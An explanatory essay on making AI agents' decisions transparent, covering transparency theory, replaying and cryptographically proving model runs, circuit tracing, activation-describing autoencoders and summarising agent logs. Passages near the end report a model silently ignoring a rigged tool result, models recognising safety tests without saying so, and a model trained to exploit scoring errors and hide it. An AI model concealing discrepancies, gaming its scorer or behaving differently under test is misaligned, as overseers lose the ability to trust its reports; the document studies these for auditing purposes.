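# Full and effective transparency: turning a complex AI agent's decisions into steps a person can follow

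## What full and effective transparency mean

In artificial intelligence, transparency is the extent to which people can find out how a system reached its output. This is harder with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday. The agent searches, opens some pages, compares prices, fills in a form and pays. Full transparency would give someone checking the booking access to the complete record: every number the system computed and every page it fetched. Effective transparency would give them an account of perhaps six steps, which the traveller could read in a minute and use to decide whether to cancel. Everything in the short account is easy to find, but a reviewer needs some reason to think that it matches what happened. The complete record would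 in principle let them check anything, if they could find the relevant part.

### Information that reaches its audience

The idea of "effective" transparency has a history in the study of government. David Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, distinguishes nominal from effective transparency. A public body's transparency is nominal when the body complies, or seems to comply, with disclosure rules but something prevents the audience from understanding the information. Its transparency is effective only if an audience can access, understand and use the information.

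Heald had worked with this distinction for about two decades. In *Fiscal Transparency* (2003) he rated British fiscal transparency as high by international standards but found a major gap between rhetoric and practice, partly because the definitions of public expenditure kept changing. *Varieties of Transparency* (2006) places the distinction beside two others: event versus process transparency, and retrospective versus real-time transparency. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), quote his point that an open organisation may still lack "external receptors capable of processing the information made available".

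Nominal and effective transparency can diverge. Organisations learn to report in the approved way, so their scores on transparency indices rise, while the amount readers learn levels off or falls. Heald calls this gap a "transparency illusion" and gives another British example. The United Kingdom does well on international indices, yet for more than 25 years the Treasury maintained that it used public-private partnerships, in which private firms provide public facilities, because they gave better value for money. In May 2018 the chief executive of the civil service, John Manzoni, told a parliamentary committee that the key motive was to keep the liabilities off the government's balance sheet.

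Heald also warns that an organisation may release so much about its inner workings that it overwhelms the people it is supposed to inform, and that a government might do this on purpose. He distinguishes the rules of a process from how it operates in a particular case. A university, for example, can publish its marking regulations without showing how the examiners settled a disagreement over one script. Someone reviewing an agent's decision usually wants to know about the particular case.

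By 2018 the phrase had appeared in research on the design of intelligent systems. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, made effective transparency a design goal but never formally defined it. They did not cite Heald and apparently arrived at the phrase independently. They argued that research on transparency tended to start from what was algorithmically possible, when it should start from what the user needs. After two studies of a program that rated the mood of people's writing, they recommended showing users something simple first and adding detail on request.

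### What there is to see inside a model and an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, building an answer one token at a time.

The computation is arithmetic on weights and activations. Weights are numbers, fixed by training, that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Activations are the values that the network computes afresh for each input, using those weights.

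Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* uses the perceptron, a design from 1958, to explain how neural networks become hard to follow. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and returns 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each with a weight of 0.6, and a threshold of 1. One active input gives 0.6, so the output is 0; two give 1.2, so the output is 1. This perceptron computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it would compute "or". Anyone can check this by hand. A large language model has billions of weights, and although each multiplication is just as simple, that no longer makes the whole calculation easy to follow. Creel points out that even in a fairly small network that classifies images, an observer with the weights and the input could trace every neuron's response and still not know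 why the network got the picture right, or how much each neuron contributed.

An agent is a language model connected to a program that acts on its output. The model produces a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, such as the name of a flight-search service with a date and two airports. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next output.

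Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference between one prediction and one agent run into symbols. A prediction is y = f(x), where x is the input and y the output, and an explanation has to relate the one to the other. A run is a trajectory,

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes (tool calls included) and o is the observation that comes back. Success and failure belong to the trajectory as a whole. If the Lisbon agent misreads the date at the start, every later step may be a perfectly competent search for flights on the wrong day. An explanation of one prediction might list the words in the input that most influenced it. Such a list is little help to someone who wants to know why the agent carried the wrong date through twenty steps and never went back to check.

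There are therefore two layers to expose, the log of the run and the activations that produced the model's part of it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes the log as a record of actions, tool calls and their outputs, with timestamps, call identifiers and intermediate states. The log leaves out nearly all the arithmetic, but it is often still too long and complex for people to inspect, especially those without technical training. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT's agent mode, which displays the agent's actions step by step. There are too many steps for users to review, and the burden may make them less inclined to oversee the agent at all. Heald would call this transparency nominal, even though nobody is trying to hide anything.

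### Opacity, and three ways to reduce it

Philosophers of science ran into the same difficulty earlier, with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly everything that bears on whether to accept the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

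Opacity in Humphreys's sense depends on the knower, much as transparency in Heald's sense depends on the audience. It also depends on which details are relevant, and one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to mention. So a complete record does not remove opacity by itself. Humphreys takes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape". It is hard to see how anyone would recognise the turbulence or the temperature in it.

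Humphreys suggested in an earlier book that a computation would become transparent if it could be slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel is unconvinced, because checking a long program could take more than a human lifetime, and a reader who finished might still not understand how the steps worked together to give the result. She also rejects his advice to stop insisting on transparency where opacity cannot be eliminated. Her reason is that transparency comes in three forms, and a scientist can have any one of them without the others.

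Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Genetic programming tends to produce programs that lack it. The computer assembles many candidate programs from small fragments, tries them on a task, swaps and mutates parts of the best ones, and repeats. The final program does the task, but it may be so long and unintuitive that nobody can say what rule it follows.

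Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they discovered coding errors that the field had not known about. The scientists had known which calculation they wanted but not how the code performed it.

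Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their measurements. Reading the algorithm or the code won't reveal these errors, because they occur in the hardware.

For the Lisbon booking, functional transparency would mean knowing the rule the agent uses to rank flights, and structural transparency would mean knowing how the weights and the surrounding program produce the ranking. The log mostly provides run transparency, since it records the searches, results and payment for this booking.

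Creel holds that removing opacity entirely requires all three forms of transparency, but that one form can be enough for a particular purpose. One of her cases is LIME, a method that explains one output of a complex model by fitting a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to its behaviour on similar inputs. For a diagnosis of flu, LIME might give the doctor a short list: sneezing, headache, no fatigue. The diagnostic system contains no such list. It weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, and a step-by-step printout of that process would be useless to a doctor. With the short list, a doctor can notice a symptom that should not be there. The list would be of little help to an engineer trying to find a fault in the system's inner workings.

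Creel is concerned with opacity that defeats even skilled people, and she excludes opacity that comes from secrecy or a reader's lack of expertise. Heald also worries about ordinary citizens faced with technical data. Agents raise both problems. The traveller cannot understand the log, and the engineer who can understand it still cannot get an explanation just by reading the activations.

### Understandability and fidelity

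Bonini's paradox, named after the Stanford business professor Charles Bonini, is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is no easier to understand than the system itself. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) makes a similar point about neural networks: revealing every mathematical operation and parameter always gives a perfectly complete explanation, but it is difficult to make an explanation both complete and interpretable. The paper calls an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. It recommends judging a method of explanation along the whole curve from most interpretable to most complete, rather than at one point. Springer and Whittaker likewise write that simplifying an algorithm for its users often makes the explanation less accurate.

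The trade-off is probably less strict than the paradox suggests. Harry Beck's 1931 design for the London Underground map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers find it easier to use because it keeps the connections right and leaves out most other details. Readers can accept some inaccuracies but not others, so it helps to divide fidelity, which is how closely an account matches the process it describes, into two parts. Soundness means that everything in the account is true of the process. Completeness, from here on, means that the account includes everything that mattered. Vineis and colleagues rate explanations of agent runs for "faithfulness" and "exhaustiveness", which are roughly the same two properties.

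The account of the Lisbon booking might read, "Compared all direct flights, booked the cheapest." If the agent looked only at the first page of results, the account is unsound. If it did compare them all but paid twice, the account is true but badly incomplete. A short account has to leave things out, but it doesn't have to contain a falsehood, and an author who chooses well will omit only what the reader doesn't need. Surrogates are a harder case because they describe one model using another that works differently, so a reader who takes them as a literal description of the original will be wrong about something.

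### The terms from here on

None of this vocabulary is settled. Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss Heald's distinction and develop their own term, "meaningful transparency", for transparency that is technically possible, connects with people's lives and gives them some way to act. They also note that interface designers may call a program transparent when its users do not notice it, which is close to the opposite of what a reviewer wants. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an older post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leaves open how much of a system's transparency is intrinsic and how much depends on the interface people use to inspect it.

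Here, full transparency means access to everything a system computed in reaching a decision: weights, inputs, internal values, tool calls and outputs. Effective transparency means information about a process that its intended reader can understand and act on. Nominal transparency is disclosure that its intended reader cannot understand or use. A simplified version of an agent's run is usually a stepwise account, a short description of the run as a sequence of steps, each covering many events or computations. The intended reader is a reviewer, anyone who has to judge the process, such as a developer, an auditor, a regulator or the traveller with the wrong ticket. The same log may be effective transparency for the developer and only nominal for the traveller. An account that misdescribes the run is neither effective nor nominal transparency, even if the traveller follows it easily, because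 it gives them a false understanding of what the agent did.

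## What a complete record of the computation shows and how it is read

A complete record of the Lisbon booking would hold everything someone needs to run the agent's model again and get the same numbers:

- the model's weights, and the code that connects the model to its tools
- every token that went into the model, including the operator's standing instructions, the traveller's request and the text of the pages the agent fetched
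- the activations at every layer of the network, for every token
- the scores the model gave to each possible next token, and the random numbers used to choose among them
- each tool call and its result, with times
- the hardware, software version and number format, since these affect rounding

The record has to include copies of the fetched pages, because the airline's site may show different prices an hour later.

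### The size of the record

A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, does about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The parameters are nearly all weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as in the perceptron. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a run of a million tokens, that gives

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so someone who checked one operation a second without a break would need about six billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. Booking a flight takes far fewer tokens, but checking a run of 10,000 tokens at that rate would still take about 60 million years.

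The rule is rough. It leaves out much of the computation in attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. That computation grows with the square of the text's length. The rule also overstates the computation in "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion per token.

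A reviewer could skip the operations and read only the values they produce. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves what a model computed. For 16,384 tokens run through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, the system has to handle about 6 × 10¹¹ intermediate values. The two-operations rule gives about 10¹⁵ operations for the same run, so the list of values is well over a thousand times shorter, but reading it at one value a second would still take about 19,000 years. The list does not fit in the computer's memory, so the program works through the model one layer at a time.

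### Replaying a run

A reviewer can use the record without reading it. They can replay the run by putting the same tokens into the same model and checking that it produces the same output. This verifies that the model named in the log produced the booking from the input in the log.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of why checking matters. In an evaluation of companies that served Kimi K2, an open-weight model, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version on rough measures of how the model called tools. The second example is a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts.

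Replaying a prompt doesn't always reproduce the output. In one test, a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though the program always took the highest-scoring token. The differences start with rounding, because computers store the model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. An example in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* keeps three digits, so 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

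Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that the same request can produce different results mainly because the number of other customers using the server varies. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its additions. The traveller's request therefore produces slightly different numbers when the server is busy. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one is chosen. An agent that puts a different word in a search query will get different results, and the rest of the run may change too. Many people blame the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time, but the company's engineers repeatedly multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU and always got exactly the same result.

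The company's remedy is to write the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this makes them somewhat slower. *LLM-42* (2026) instead describes a system that generates tokens the fast way, checks them, and rolls back any that fail. Exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that two machines with the same type of GPU produced identical results, down to the last bit, across 10,000 runs. A different type of GPU produced scores that differed by about one part in ten million.

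Most commercial services do not run this way, so Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates rounding. When a model picks its next token, the program adds a random amount g to each token's score ℓ, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and takes the token with the highest total. A provider and a verifier who start from the same random seed get the same random amounts. The verifier doesn't generate a new answer. It feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and, at each position, compares the provider's token t* with the token t̂ that it would have chosen itself:

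δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

If the tokens are the same, δ is zero. An occasional small δ is probably due to rounding, but many large ones suggest that the provider used another model or other settings. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished the proper model almost perfectly from a copy with weights stored in 4 bits each, a common way to save money. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in temperature when the honest runs came from two types of GPU.

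Comparing activations is quicker, and a compressed fingerprint of them detects the 4-bit copy after two tokens. However, a dishonest provider could write any text, run the proper model over it and submit the activations, which would match perfectly even though the model had not written the text.

### Proving a run without the weights

Replaying the computation requires the weights, which many companies keep secret, but cryptography lets a client check an output without them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights that keeps it from later substituting different ones. It then sends the client a mathematical proof that the committed weights produce the given output from the given prompt.

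Until recently, these proofs were very slow to produce. An earlier system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system proves a pass of 4,096 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and one core of an ordinary processor can check the proof in 19 seconds. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

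Solberg avoids the rounding problem by replacing floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, but the resulting model chooses the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The proof covers the whole-number model, so it is useful only if the provider serves that version. It also leaks a little information about the weights, which makes it better suited to models whose weights are public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with his own, keeps the weights hidden and works with Llama 4 Maverick. However, its default proof covers one token and cannot show that a provider cut a reply short.

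*FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets the harder goal of producing proofs about the floating-point model that a company actually serves, without revealing the model's weights or design. Such a proof would show that the provider has a record of a computation that follows the rules, but not which machine did the work.

Proving only a sample of the computation takes less work than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the whole record and then reveals a few values along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also fixes the record before picking the chunks to prove, which always include the ones next to the input and the output. The record must be fixed first because a provider who knew the sample in advance could do those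 parts honestly and fake the rest.

All of these methods prove that a particular computation took place, but the proof would be just as valid if the agent had booked the wrong day.

### From numbers to meaning

A reviewer who has the weights can also change one activation, rerun the rest of the network and see how the output changes. If setting an activation to zero turns "Friday" into "Saturday", and the effect is too big to be rounding error, that activation helped produce "Friday".

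This is much better evidence than a correlation, but the reviewer has to know which of the billions of values to change and what the change means. Single neurons are a poor guide because, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, a neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A neuron that matters for "Friday" might also respond to recipes and legal citations, and the record includes no label for what it represents.

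In *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), Daniel Filan distinguished algorithms that are mechanistically transparent from ones that are merely interpretable. He imagined tools that would turn a network into something like pseudocode, the outline programmers write before the real program, which developers could understand without running the network. Each operation in it would break down into simpler ones, until the pieces were small enough to work through with pen and paper. An algorithm is merely interpretable if people can make sense of what it does but lack such a breakdown. The short list of flu symptoms that LIME gives a doctor makes a diagnosis interpretable in this weaker sense. The full record contains the entire mechanism but provides neither kind of understanding.

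### Tracing one answer through a model

Circuit tracing is one of the most thorough attempts to recover a readable mechanism from a commercial model. Anthropic published it in two papers in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the time. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

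The researchers begin by training a replacement for part of the model. Language models of this type alternate between attention layers and MLP layers, which use neurons to process the information at each token. The replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the MLP layers with *features*, artificial neurons that are inactive most of the time. For layer ℓ,

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

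ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Here x is the information available at that layer, a is the list of feature values, and ŷ is the approximation of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. The sum in the second line lets a feature contribute to its own layer and every later one. Training reduces the difference between ŷ and the real output and penalises active features. The largest replacement for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Because each feature is rarely active, a researcher can often give it a label, such as "Texas", by reading the texts that activate it.

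This is a rough surrogate, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7% on Haiku. The researchers also ran a replacement in place of a smaller, 18-layer model, on prompts that the model answered correctly but without high confidence. The replacement and the original model agreed on the most likely next token half the time.

To study one prompt, the researchers add an *error term* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original model's, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the error terms and fixed attention patterns guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

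Next they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from node s to node t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

which is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has a value of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6. Adding up all the arrows into the "Texas" feature gives its total input, before the threshold.

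Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning algorithm deletes the nodes and arrows that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show the same graph pruned to four sizes. Their completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still accounts for. Error terms and deleted nodes lower the score.

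| Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it possible to read in one sitting but lowers the score by about a third, an unusually clear example of the trade-off in Bonini's paradox. Many pruned graphs are much bigger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

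The researchers then group the features by hand. In the acronym prompt, they grouped three features that responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, because it mattered only that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that handled all the cases they needed. For sums of two numbers below 100, they could check every feature against every possible problem, and they found many mistakes in their labels. For instance, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

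For the Dallas prompt, the grouped diagram had an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas", and arrows from "Texas" and "capital" that led on to "say Austin". It also had a path to the answer that skipped the intermediate step.

This account describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and hardly changed the "Texas" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

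The swap is strong evidence that the model used a "Texas" step, especially since the researchers chose the groups before measuring the effects. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the diagram, because researchers generally change whole groups of features at once and choose the layers where the change has the most effect, while the graph's predictions are much more detailed. Ameisen and colleagues tested some of these predictions by making the same changes in the patched replacement and the real model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Section 6 returns to causal abstraction, a more formal way to test whether a simple description matches a network.

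### Coverage and cost

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even in those they estimate that they found only a small part of the mechanism.

Some failures occur because the method copies the attention patterns and so cannot explain them. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking option B as correct, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Another prompt was a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they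 can miss the cause when an answer depends on a feature being switched off. For example, a familiar name can suppress the features for "can't answer", and the model then makes something up.

When the method works, someone with practice can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. In its summary of the research, Anthropic said the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. The company later released open-source tools so that outsiders could trace other models.

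These graphs don't scale to an agent's whole run because each one explains a single output token. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens and each graph takes an hour, tracing every token would take 25 years of full-time work, even if every graph succeeded. A reviewer has to choose a few tokens, such as the date in the agent's first search for flights, and first needs a simpler account of the run to choose them well.

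A person who studies one of these diagrams sees a selection of hand-labelled groups from a pruned graph of a replacement model, not the full record. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a maths problem". A circuit diagram is selective, much like the six-step account of the Lisbon booking. The diagram's advantage is that researchers can test a claim in it by changing the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

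### Complete understanding or useful answers

Results like these have divided researchers over whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this was no longer its main strategy. Neel Nanda and his colleagues were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. They proposed starting from a specific safety problem and choosing a task on which a method could visibly succeed or fail, such as finding the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. They also recommended trying simple methods first, like prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and using complicated ones only if those fail.

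Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding a mechanism helps most when behaviour cannot settle the question. For example, a trustworthy model and one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave may act the same way in every test. He also thought the field was making progress, partly through networks trained to have few connections, which are easier to read.

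Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to guess what a model is doing. If researchers can guess, they can use a method that takes little work, such as a probe, a simple classifier that looks for one chosen concept in the activations. Lindsey and colleagues expect guessing to become the hard part as models improve. For example, when they asked a model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". They had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme, and a researcher testing only for improvisation could have missed the early rhyme features.

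The same authors, however, warn against relying on their method for safety audits. If it found no sign of deception in a model, they write, that would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed it. This supports the DeepMind team's view for now. Someone who has to judge a particular run now should probably use whatever works on similar cases where the answer is known. Gao's argument is about a harder problem, a model that behaves well in all the known cases. Complete reverse-engineering would help there if anyone managed it.

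### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods translate activations directly into words without tracing the mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents the most ambitious version. The motive, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that the output of earlier tools, including attribution graphs, is still complex.

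The method uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. A *verbalizer* receives the activation h from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it, z. A *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the difference small:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. If the paragraphs say nothing useful about the activation, the reconstructor can only guess. The researchers convert the error into a score that is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their finished systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

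This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The summaries may have introduced a bias, since the researchers had asked Opus to imagine what a model would be "thinking" as it read the text.

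During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. A log would record both numbers but not the reason for the difference. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model was reading the question, and they outweighed the tool's result.

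In another case, early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Long before the reply began, the descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

Editing a description tests more directly whether it reflects the model's plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description from the "grab it" couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the real model's activations. The model then tended to end its couplet with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the couplets were odd, but the result would be hard to explain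 if the description had nothing to do with the model's plan.

Descriptions of what a model suspects are harder to check, because nobody can look up the right answer. The researchers wanted to know whether the model recognised safety tests without mentioning it. They checked the descriptions by changing the situation in ways that ought to affect its suspicion. The descriptions mentioned testing less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more often when they pushed the activations in a "this is a test" direction. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In an evaluation designed to tempt the model into blackmail, the descriptions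 showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript.

They also tested the method on a task with a known answer, as the DeepMind team recommends. An AI auditor had to work out why another model behaved strangely. That model's makers had trained it to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors with the descriptions could find the cause without seeing any training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. But when auditors could search the documents that had taught the model about these errors, they could find the cause from the search alone, and the descriptions did not help.

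The most serious weakness is confabulation. The descriptions make many false claims about the text the model has just read, and the rate did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean royal history, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Broad claims about the theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. These checks work because researchers can compare the description with the text, which they cannot do for claims about what the model was planning. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, and it may infer something plausible that was never in the activation.

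Activation oracles, another family of tools, answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by ten percentage points. A question also gives the oracle a hint it can use to make up an answer. Descriptions written without a question avoid that problem, and the researchers use them mainly to form hypotheses, which they test by other means.

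Each description is about 500 tokens long and covers one activation at one layer. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A full set of descriptions for the million-token run would be about 500 million tokens long.

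## Cutting an agent's run into steps after the fact

A reviewer who needs an account of a whole run usually starts with the log, which is mostly in words and far shorter than the record of the computation. To turn the log into steps, a person or program divides the recorded events into units, groups the units by goal, labels each group, links groups that depend on each other, and keeps pointers back to the log. Nearly every stage loses details, and some also introduce mistakes.

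Suppose a user asks an agent which of two language models is more accurate on a set of 400 questions. Model A answers 380 of them and gets 285 right. Model B answers 300 and gets 240 right. If unanswered questions count as wrong, A leads by 71% to 60% (285/400 against 240/400). If the agent leaves them out, B leads by 80% to 75% (240/300 against 285/380). Either rule can be sensible, but the user never chose one. This example builds on the point in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) that an unstated rule for unanswered questions can reverse a ranking of models.

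A shortened log of the run might look like this:

| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks which model is more accurate |
| 2 | The agent opens the file of 400 questions |
| 3 | It runs model A and saves 380 answers |
| 4 | It runs model B and saves 300 answers |
| 5 | It writes a 60-line scoring script, in which line 41 skips blank answers |
| 6 | It runs the script, which stops because a file path is wrong |
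| 7 | It corrects the path |
| 8 | It runs the script again and gets 0.75 for A and 0.80 for B |
| 9 | It tells the user that B is more accurate |

One account of this run has four steps:

1. Loaded the questions.
2. Ran both models.
3. Scored both models.
4. Reported that B is more accurate, 80% to 75%.

Another account has a different third step: "Scored each model only on the questions it answered, leaving out 20 for A and 100 for B (event 5, line 41)."

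The first account is sound, since everything in it is true, but it is incomplete in a way that could lead the user to pick the wrong model. The second is about twenty words longer, and it would be better still if it added that A leads when blanks count as wrong. No event in the log contains that fact, so the writer has to work it out from the answer counts.

### Recording the events and dividing them

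The log has a big advantage over the agent's description of its own work because the surrounding program records each tool call as it happens. But the log often leaves out the agent's reasons. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. Only 11.5% of the sessions included any of the model's written reasoning, and the median passage was 40 characters long. A log like that would show that the scoring script skips blanks but not why.

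Logs can also mislead if they separate a tool call from its result. Sun and colleagues instruct log annotators to treat a call without a result as proof only of an attempt. If we reconstructed the example from calls alone, event 6 would look like a success, and the agent would appear to have scored the models twice.

There is no agreed smallest step to divide a log into. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for labelling the steps of agent runs. The tool reads six log formats, and the format determines the size of the steps. One format separates messages, tool calls and tool results, while another has only whole messages. Some logs put a sub-agent's whole series of searches into one block of text, which the tool has to split.

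Large units can hide errors. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a team of agents answered a trivia question correctly, so a single label for the run would be "success". But the run included eight wasted search cycles and a check in which one agent reasoned that a man was a software engineer, then confirmed that he was an actor. If the units are very small, the reader is soon back to reading the whole log.

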